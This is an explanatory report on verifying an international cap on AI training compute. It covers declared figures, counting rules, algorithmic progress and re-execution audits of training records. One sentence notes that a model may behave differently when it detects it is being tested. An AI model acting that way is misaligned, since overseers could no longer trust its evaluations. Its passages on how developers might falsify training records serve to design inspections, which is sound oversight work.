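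But the match might mean very little. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a developer that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may base the figure on information about the computing resources. If the developer multiplied chip-days by a standard power rating, the energy figure will agree with the chip-days even when the chip-days are false. A meter reading from the electricity company would be separate evidence. The oversight body should therefore ask how the developer obtained each figure.

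Estimates of training compute can also be too imprecise to show whether a run near the cap complied. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training compute from the hardware or from the architecture. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. With that margin and a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a run declared at 9.7 × 10^23 could have used up to 1.26 × 10^24. The developer would have to declare about 7.7 × 10^23 or less for a reviewer to be sure that the run stayed below the cap.

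Rounding causes a similar problem, because the EU form lets developers round chip-days to one significant figure. An entry of 30,000 could mean anything from 25,000 to 35,000, or about 8.6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. This is tolerable in the EU, where passing a threshold brings extra duties, but negotiators of a treaty that prohibited runs above the threshold would want exact chip-hours.

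A developer who lies consistently is harder to catch. Suppose it trains on 15 trillion tokens for six months but declares only the first 28 days, with the right number of chips, tokens and megawatt-hours for that period. It reports that the same chips spent the next five months running a chatbot. The declared figures agree with each other, and the electricity bill fits too, since the chips were busy throughout. The reviewer would need evidence of what the chips were doing in those five months, or a training record that inspectors could use to check the token count by re-running the training.

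### Estimating the amount of data from the finished model

Since the finished model is the product of all its training, one might hope to work backwards from it to the number of tokens. There is a real signal to work with, because a model trained on more text usually predicts new text better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

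prediction error ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The prediction error is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the words that come next. The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which training cannot remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of about 1.91 after 2.4 trillion tokens and 1.86 after 15 trillion, so more than six times as much training lowers the error by only 3%. A reviewer could measure the error and solve the formula for the number of tokens, but a small mistake in the formula would change the answer a lot. If its prediction were off by 1%, the estimate for the legal model could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4 trillion tokens.

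The one percent figure is optimistic because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, using their own data and methods. Another developer might get the same improvement from cleaner text or a better training method, and later training on worked problems or human ratings can change how well a model predicts ordinary text. A developer accused of using too many tokens could plausibly reply that its data was better. Performance far above what the declared training would suggest is a good reason to inspect the developer, but it doesn't prove a violation.

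A reviewer could also test whether particular documents were in the training data. Models sometimes assign unusually high probabilities to passages they were trained on. If such tests were reliable, a reviewer could test a random sample from a large collection of text to estimate how much of the collection the developer had used. Michael Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests on language models in 2024 and found that most did little better than guessing. One reason is that a developer typically trains on a huge number of documents and uses each only a few times, so a single document has little effect on the model. Even a perfect test would miss text that the reviewer had never collected. It would also reveal little about how many times the developer used each document, which matters because every additional pass takes as much computation as the one before.

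These methods might distinguish a model trained on 100 billion tokens from one trained on 10 trillion. But they are too imprecise to show whether a developer stopped at 2.3 trillion or went on to 3 trillion, and compliance with a treaty would depend on differences of that size.

### What developers disclose now

European law already requires developers to document most of these facts. Annex XI of the EU AI Act covers the technical documentation that developers keep for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, and for national authorities. Crowell's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm's summary, lists architecture and parameters among the technical information in the documentation. The Model Documentation Form breaks it down into fields, with different precision for different readers:

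| Item | What the AI Office can request | What national authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | The same |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days | A range, such as one to three months |
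| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy | Two significant figures | The same |

The AI Office would have enough information for the consistency checks above, apart from the missing field for active parameters. National authorities would not, because their version could show a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP both as 10^24. The 20-word architecture description is also far too short for anyone to recompute the parameter count. It could acceptably start with "A transformer", a term that covers nearly every large language model.

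The AI Office gets this information only by requesting specific items, and it must state its legal basis and purpose and show that the items are strictly necessary for its work. Developers who don't sign the Code of Practice must demonstrate compliance another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An oversight body could start from the form, but it would want the answers before training rather than on request.

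Companies disclose much less to the public. Wan and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no questions to score how much 13 companies disclose about their main models of spring 2025. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Only IBM and Writer, a smaller company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. The companies thought to use the most training compute disclosed the least about it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size of their training data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. Only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train the model.

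A company can lose a point for compute and still publish much of what readers need to estimate it. DeepSeek did not disclose the total compute for its R1 model in a form that satisfied Wan and colleagues, but it published the model, the size of its data, the training time and the hardware. A reader can therefore estimate the total from the model and data size, estimate it again from the hardware and training time, and compare the results.

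The average score was 58 in the previous edition, but the fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the 100 questions were new and some others were stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing compute and energy figures it had published a year earlier.

IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything and remain in business, although IBM mainly serves corporate customers and wasn't competing to build the largest model. The low scores elsewhere don't mean that the companies lack the records, because Wan and colleagues assessed public disclosure. A company that refuses to tell its competitors how much compute it used might tell an inspector in confidence, though it might refuse that too.

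### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute even when its developer discloses nothing. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a public database of AI models that includes such estimates. If a developer has published the number of active parameters and tokens, the main calculation is one multiplication, and most of the error comes from extra training stages and from work that the formula omits. Scher and colleagues drew on estimates like these for a chart of well-known models, and noted that only some of the models had confident figures because so little data is public.

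For a closed model, the estimator has to infer the inputs from visible evidence such as the price, the speed of the answers, the size of the company's data centres or the model's test results. Suppose the estimator knows the active parameters to within a factor of three in either direction and the tokens to within a factor of two. These uncertainties multiply, so if the central estimate is 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24. The lower figure is well within the cap and would need only routine approval under the MIRI draft, while the upper one is nearly as large as the 15-trillion-token run.

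Knowing which chips the developer used, and for how long, can narrow the range. A company with access to only 1,000 H100s can't perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. The same check rules out almost nothing for a company with 100,000 of them, which could finish that run in less than two days. Outside estimates of this quality could expose a run of 10^26 FLOP that a developer had declared as 10^24, but they couldn't settle a dispute over whether the true figure was 0.9 or 1.2 × 10^24.

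## What has to count toward the limit?

A cap of 10^24 FLOP needs a rule for adding up the computation used to make a model. Developers rarely build a model in a single training run that starts from random parameters. They might start from a model that another company published, train it on maths problems and text written by a larger model, and then average its parameters with those of an earlier version. The final model could be far below the cap under one counting rule and above it under another.

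The European Commission has published detailed counting rules for its 10^25 threshold. Developers must generally include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. A treaty that prohibits training runs may need some stricter rules.

### Further training of an existing model

Most of a language model's training is usually pre-training, a long first stage on general text. The MIRI draft calls everything after that post-training, and prohibits any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. This rule mainly targets models from before the agreement, since any further training of those counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, and the draft would let people keep using them but not make large modifications.

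Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, so the rule against larger unmonitored clusters protects this limit much less well than it protects the main cap. Scher and colleagues accept that the permitted cluster might have to shrink to eight chips, which would take a year to reach the same total.

Other rules compare the compute used for further training with the compute used to train the original model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model in the EU generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed that American rules count further training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They estimated that performance improves by about 2%,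 a statistically significant amount, when further training reaches 14.4% of the original compute.

| Rule | Original model: 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Original model: 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, fixed limit | 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 4.5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^23 |
| EU, one third | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

A percentage may work for deciding who has to report, but it would be a poor basis for a prohibition because the most capable models would get the largest allowance for further training.

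The MIRI limit applies to each post-training run, and the draft doesn't say whether to add successive runs together. Four runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model would each be legal, though together they come to 3.6 × 10^23. Applying the limit to a running total for each model would prevent this. For each new run, the developer would identify the starting model, ideally with a digital fingerprint of its file, and report the total so far and the FLOP of the new run.

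*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives two reasons not to count further training after pre-training. It usually takes little computation compared with pre-training, and many different users retrain the same model, so measuring it again each time is impractical. The paper notes one exception to the first reason, a small robotics model, Swift, whose further training took about twice as much computation as its pre-training. A treaty could address the practical problem by ignoring runs below 10^20 FLOP, since it would take a thousand runs of that size to reach the post-training limit.

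### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, most of which the developer may throw away.

Suppose a model with 20 billion active parameters writes 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer uses a tenth of them to adjust the parameters. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the writing takes 10^23 FLOP. Training on the selected tenth takes another 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If only the training counts, the run is well within the MIRI limit on post-training, but including the writing brings the total to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is prohibited.

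The MIRI definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether computation spent on discarded attempts counts. Under the European Commission's rule for model-generated data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. A treaty should apply the same rule to discarded attempts in reinforcement learning.

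The grader is often a model too. The Commission lets developers leave out the computation used to train the grader, but its general rule suggests that they should count the computation used to run it. A grader as large as the model in the example would use another 10^23 FLOP to read all the attempts. A report on reinforcement learning would therefore need to give the number of tokens the model wrote, the number the grader read and the number used for adjustments, along with the active parameters of both models and the chip-hours for each part. The model may write its attempts on different chips from those used to adjust it, so the operator would have to attribute both groups of chips to the same run.

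### Data and answers from other models

A developer can also train on text from a different model. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, and the developer uses the best 100 billion of those tokens to train a model with 10 billion parameters. The training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval under the MIRI draft. But writing the text took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and counting that would bring the run under monitoring.

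The Commission counts the compute used to generate training text unless the text is publicly accessible. It makes this exception because developers may be unable to tell such text from the rest of the public internet. The exception is fair to a developer who collects the text without knowing where it came from. A treaty could keep it for that developer but count the compute toward the limit for anyone who generated the text or paid for it, even if they published it.

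Distillation means training a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The student benefits from the computation used to train the teacher, which counting rules could treat in several ways. The Commission doesn't count this computation. Counting all of it would make every student of DeepSeek-R1 illegal, even a tiny model for sorting medical records, because training DeepSeek-R1 alone took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

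Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that reuse of this kind saves up to a factor of ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP would then count as 2 × 10^24 FLOP. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. A simpler rule would extend the 10^23 post-training limit to students of models above the cap. This would give the same allowance as the tenfold multiplier, since 10^23 is a tenth of the cap.

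The developer would have to name the teacher model and report how much of its output the student model was trained on. If the teacher runs on another company's servers, that company's bills provide an outside check on the report. If the developer runs a downloaded teacher on its own chips, the evidence has to come from the developer's data centre.

### Merged, enlarged and abandoned models

Developers can average the parameters of several models to produce one that is better than any of them. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the merged models, so merging three separately trained models of 4 × 10^23 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the models share an ancestor, a treaty should count that ancestor's compute only once. For example, if two versions of a 6 × 10^23 FLOP model each added 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training, merging them would give a total of 9 × 10^23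 FLOP. To calculate this, the oversight body would need a record of which earlier models each model was built from.

A developer can also enlarge a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation needed to train the larger model from scratch. The computation counted toward the limit should at least include the original model's training, and they would also adjust the total for the saving.

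Abandoned experiments are harder to classify. The Commission excludes them if they contribute only lessons for the researchers. The MIRI draft explicitly includes large searches for the best training settings if they adjust a model's parameters. This stricter approach would make inspection easier, because an inspector at a busy data centre would not have to decide whether a run was an experiment or part of training the final model. But the draft would still have to say whether these runs count toward the final model's total or only as separate runs.

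### Number formats

Because chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits, the rules also need a way to compare operations in different number formats. The Commission counts every operation equally. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the number of operations performed and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations.

The draft doesn't define that equivalence. If it is proportional to the number of bits, 6 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit arithmetic would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the cap. The same number in 8-bit arithmetic would still count as 6 × 10^23, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit would not lower the total. The report should list the type of chip and the format used in each stage of training, since the hardware estimate depends on both.

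### What happens to a fixed cap

Even a perfect count would mean less each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall per year. After three years, developers would need only a twenty-seventh of the original amount:

10^24 / (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

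Sixteen H100s could do that much in about ten weeks, outside any monitored facility. A run that used the full 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP using the original methods.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly three- to fourfold a year.

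Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on a common scale and compared the scores with models' training compute and release dates. Its central estimate is sixfold a year. For models that made the best use of their computation, the estimate is ninefold, with a range from threefold to 40-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and estimates about sixtyfold, using a subjectively weighted average. One commenter on the forum copy called that an overestimate but also thought threefold was too low.

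| Fall per year | Where the figure comes from | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |
| 9-fold | The same, most efficient models | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.5 days |
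| 60-fold | MIRI, catching up | 4.6 × 10^18 | 12 minutes |

The last row is not a reliable forecast, because a rate that high may not last three years. The spread is still a problem for anyone setting a threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that almost all the evidence points to a several-fold fall each year, but that changing some statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

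Progress may also be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that most of the gains in pre-training between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. If this is right, part of the measured progress happened because runs kept getting larger, and a cap would stop that part. The evidence relies on extrapolation, though, and a cap wouldn't prevent someone from discovering a method that works well at small scale.

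### Four responses

Negotiators could lower the cap to keep capability constant, but the limit would become harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold per year, they would have to reduce the cap from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP within three years. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one. By then, inspectors would be looking for individual chips, and small sites are already the hardest to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and consider it morally undesirable anyway. Each reduction would also prohibit more of the harmless training that the original cap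 allowed.

An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, had a threshold that would have adjusted automatically. Besides models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, it covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause, which the drafters later removed, would have spared legislators from guessing the rate of progress, but it would have required developers to predict a model's performance before training it.

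Capability tests address the treaty's purpose more directly. The MIRI draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the oversight body can notice when the thresholds need to change. But these tests come after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

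The later MIRI draft includes a list of approved techniques, which the version on the book's website lacks. This list would let the oversight body refuse a new method even when the run was far below the cap. Useful improvements, including ones that make models safer or cheaper, would have to wait for approval, and companies might have to reveal trade secrets to get a method listed.

Small experiments may not be enough to decide what belongs on the list. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it by a thousand at 10^25 FLOP. A reviewer who saw only the small test would approve the method as a minor improvement. The list would also not affect runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval.

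The most controversial response is to restrict the research itself. The MIRI draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Some of this research could continue under monitoring and some would be prohibited, as would funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

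Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because a limit on computation alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods. They worry about the steady yearly fall in the computation needed, about entirely different approaches to AI that would use much less of it, and about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress. An annual review of the cap could come too late after a discovery like that. Critics can reply that the line between a better medical model and a better general method is often unclear, and that a government could use the rules to suppress research it dislikes.

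### What inspectors could learn about research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check compliance with such restrictions. Some are familiar, such as whistleblowing, interviews and resident auditors, but others would need considerable development.

Reviewing training code is one of the measures he considers especially valuable. A developer who wanted to train on monitored chips would submit all the code, and inspectors or automated tools would check whether each method was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A new and relevant method would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. The review works even if the research was done in secret, because the developer would need a large, monitored data centre to benefit fully from the result. The review can't detect a method that someone both develops and uses on hidden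 chips.

Automated review could protect trade secrets by reporting only that a piece of code contained a prohibited method. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the tool received the right code every time and that nobody could get prohibited code past it. Better training data is harder to police than better code. A treaty could, for example, limit the share of training text written by AI models, but methods for proving which data a developer used aren't ready.

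Experiments are also much smaller than final training runs. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett that developers could have developed around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, and the MIRI draft would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to be sure an idea worked at scale would need more chips and would be easier to notice.

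Researchers may be easier to monitor than their experiments. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough to interview and to check where they work. He guesses that a ban would reduce effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, since most people and companies obey the law. But monitoring researchers depends on humans doing the research. If AI systems take over most of it, a secret project would need chips but hardly any people, which is a good reason to agree on restrictions before that happens. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

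### The cap and its purpose

A developer can comply with the limit and still defeat its purpose. Three years into the agreement, a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal under an unchanged limit, but if algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year, it would match a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. An inefficient translation model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, however, would break the limit without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

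Computation used after training can also improve a model's performance. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more computation to produce answers can usually make up for about a hundred times less training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP might match one trained with 10^24 if its operator used enough computation on each answer. No rule for counting training compute would include this extra computation, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

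Complying with the cap therefore achieves only part of the treaty's purpose, and a smaller part each year unless the parties lower the cap or slow the research. The oversight body should report separately on compliance with the cap and on progress toward the treaty's purpose. It can calculate whether the declared runs stayed below 10^24 FLOP. To judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous, it would have to rely on capability tests, reviews of code and interviews with researchers, and its conclusion would be much less certain.

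## Can inspectors confirm that a declared training run was reported truthfully?

The finished model doesn't show how many tokens the developer used, so an inspector who doubts the declared total needs evidence from the training itself. The best source is the training record: the code, references to the data, and copies of the model saved during training. The inspector can check this record by re-execution, which means starting from one saved copy and repeating the declared training. If the record is true, this should produce the next saved copy.

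Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this for every developer would need as much computation as all of them combined. Researchers therefore propose re-running a random sample of each run.

### How re-execution works

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the basic scheme for checking rules on large training runs. Suppose a developer declares the compliant run from the earlier example, in which 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens in 28 days.

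Before training, the developer gives the inspector cryptographic hashes of the code, the data and the order in which the model will see the data. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer can therefore keep the files private but cannot swap them for others later.

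During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and submits its hash. The copy has to include the parameters and whatever else is needed to resume training on the same path. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists these other items, including the running averages that guide each adjustment, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data.

The inspector chooses which segments to check only after receiving all the hashes, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could record those segments honestly and falsify the rest. In the design by Xia and colleagues, a random number published after the developer has sealed the record determines the choice, so the inspector can't control it either. Their prototype used locally generated random numbers instead.

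For each chosen segment, the developer loads the starting copy, the code and the data onto machines that both sides trust. The inspector confirms that the files match the hashes, runs the segment, and compares the result with the next saved copy.

Re-execution also shows how many experts a model's router selected for each token during training, which the finished file can't reveal.

### How many segments to check

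If the inspector draws segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − share of false segments)^(number of checks)

If 1% of segments are false and the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that the developer committed to the record before the segments were chosen, that they were chosen at random, and that a false segment always fails when the inspector re-runs it.

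The amount of computation the inspector needs depends on how finely the developer divided the run. With 10,000 segments, each covers about four minutes of training on the 1,000 chips, and rerunning 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation. That is about 840 chip-days, or a little over eight days on 100 H100s.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Share of the run to re-run for a 95% chance |
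|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 3% | 95% |

The last row matters because a developer could hide a lot of training with one false segment. Suppose the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens but reported fewer. If it understated the tokens used in every segment, a handful of checks would expose this. But it could also leave a long stretch of training out of the record and join the two ends. Only the segment with the join would be false, so 300 random checks would have just a 3% chance of finding it.

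Inspectors therefore need to supplement random sampling with a test that takes less computation and covers every segment. One such test measures how far the parameters moved between each saved copy and the next. A join between two runs usually produces an abnormally large jump, and the inspector can re-run that segment first. When Choi and colleagues simulated a record made from two different runs, the jump was clearly visible.

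Dividing the run into more segments also requires more storage. If the developer stores each parameter and its two running averages at four bytes each, one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 840 gigabytes, and 10,000 copies take 8.4 million gigabytes. Saving a copy every 2,000 training steps would take far less storage. But at 4 million tokens per step, the run has only about 575,000 steps, so there would be fewer than 300 segments. If three of them were false, the inspector would have to re-run about 63% of the training for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

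Choi and colleagues suggest a way to store fewer copies of the model while keeping checks practical. The inspector picks a long segment of the training run, and the developer repeats it on its own chips, saving copies at shorter intervals. The inspector then re-runs a few of the short segments between those copies. The developer has to do some of the work twice, but neither side has to store millions of gigabytes.

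### What researchers have tested

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. In some runs they secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. Re-running the segment exposed both additions.

They also developed a test that doesn't require any retraining. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, but this improvement gradually fades. The inspector can therefore take a small sample of the text from each segment and check whether the model's predictions improved at the right point in the record. This is possible because the inspector has copies of the model from just before and just after it was supposedly trained on the text, not only the finished model.

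The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in published copies of the Pythia models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues estimate that running their new tests on a 1% sample of the data would take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training. Re-running segments for the 300 checks above would bring the total to about 4.3%. The test can't detect data that the developer never declared, because the inspector has no copy of that text to test with.

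The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the formula for training compute, or about 1/150,000 of the treaty cap of 10^24. Later researchers have worked with larger models but much shorter training. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These were fine-tuning runs in which the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on.

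Xia and colleagues also tried directing more of the checks at steps that looked unusual, such as those with a sudden change in prediction error. For two kinds of cheating that changed the size of the adjustments, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with random checks. When the cheating was skipping steps, which looked ordinary, the audit took 38% longer. They chose the number of checks knowing which steps were false, which a real inspector wouldn't know. Directed checks are a useful addition to random ones, but a developer who knows what looks suspicious can try to make false steps look normal.

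### When honest results don't match

Two honest runs of the same code can produce different models. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that runs with different random starting parameters end at different, equally valid results. The developer can prevent this by recording the starting parameters. But small differences in arithmetic remain even when the starting parameters, data and code are identical.

Computers round after most operations, so the order of operations can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, which equals 0.002. An Nvidia A100 processor gives 0.0020, while an Nvidia L40S gives 0, because the two chips add and round differently. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step starts from the result of the previous one.

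Repeated training runs can differ even on one type of chip. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes pairs of runs with the same starting model, settings and random seed. In short tests, their prediction errors matched for two steps and diverged at the third. The researchers hadn't switched on the settings that force operations into a fixed order. Without those settings, an inspector can't check a declared run just by repeating it and comparing hashes, because "a hash mismatch proves nothing" (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026).

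One remedy is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues compare the distance between the two end points with the distance the parameters moved during the segment:

error = distance between declared and re-run results / average distance moved from the start

If the parameters moved 10 units in both versions and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. Each segment starts from a declared copy, so small differences can't build up over the whole run. The inspector has to set a tolerance that catches false records without failing honest developers.

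In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) set the tolerance by experiment. They ran the same training on different processors, measured how much the adjustments to the parameters differed, and treated any larger difference as a violation. Across ten GPUs, they wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when the training settings stayed the same. When they reused a tolerance for other datasets, settings or processors, they wrongly rejected 0.055% on average and 1.1% at worst. Every attempt at cheating they tested failed, including one designed with knowledge of the tolerance.

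If a false-alarm rate of 0.5% applied independently to each of 300 segments, an honest developer would fail at least one check 78% of the time. It would fail 1.5 checks on average, compared with about 4.5 for a developer with 1% false segments. At a false-alarm rate of 0.055%, the honest developer's chance of failing at least one check would fall to 15%. An inspector should therefore respond to a failure by running the segment again, preferably on the type of chip the developer used, before accusing anyone.

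The alternative is to make the results match exactly, as Xia and colleagues did by fixing the rules for the arithmetic. This makes comparison easy, but turning off the features that cause variation often slows the chips considerably. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved exact matches across three types of processor. In their method, the developer trains at higher precision than the final model needs, rounds the results, and records the direction of rounding whenever another chip might round differently. The auditor then copies those decisions. The method worked for models of up to 117 million parameters, but it used 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower than the formats large developers use.

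Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia processors add and round, then wrote software that does the same on an ordinary computer processor. In every test, it perfectly reproduced large matrix multiplications, the main operation in training. The developer doesn't have to change anything, but the inspector has to know which chip the developer used. Ordinary processors are also much slower at this arithmetic, so the method is better suited to checking a small disputed calculation than hundreds of full segments.

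| Approach | Where researchers tested it | Main drawback for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tolerance, Choi and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | A small deviation can hide within it |
| Tolerance set by experiment, Su and colleagues | Language, image and diffusion models on ten GPUs | False alarms add up over many checks |
| Fixed arithmetic, Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 7 to 14 billion parameters | May slow the original training |
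| Recorded rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | Up to 117 million parameters | Slow arithmetic and extra storage |
| Imitating the chip, Badash and colleagues | Individual matrix multiplications | Slow for whole segments |

None of these tests covers the full pre-training of a model near the cap. Fine-tuning involves the same kind of calculation as pre-training, so there is reason to expect the methods to scale, but thousands of chips working together introduce more variation and more breakdowns. An oversight body would want at least one large trial with a cooperative developer before relying on any of these methods.

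The reported overhead also varies. Su and colleagues' system requires 14.3% more computation than an unverified run, not counting the experiments to set the tolerance. Shavit expected developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

### Records that only look consistent

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the idea of checking saved copies, before the treaty proposals, to show who had done the work of training a model. A cheat in that setting wants to claim the model without doing the training, so producing a false record only has to take more computation than producing an honest one. A state hiding a prohibited run might willingly use twice the computation. It also has the real record to work from, which a thief usually wouldn't have.

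Other researchers later showed that a dishonest developer could construct records that passed the original checks. Some methods relied on a convenient starting point, and others on choosing or rearranging the data so that training led to a result the developer already had.

Choi and colleagues prevent the developer from choosing the starting parameters or the order of the data. They compute a random seed from the hashes of all the training data, and the seed determines both. Changing one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order, so a developer can't find data that leads to the desired result and then keep that data in a convenient order. The developer may add its own random number to run several experiments on the same data.

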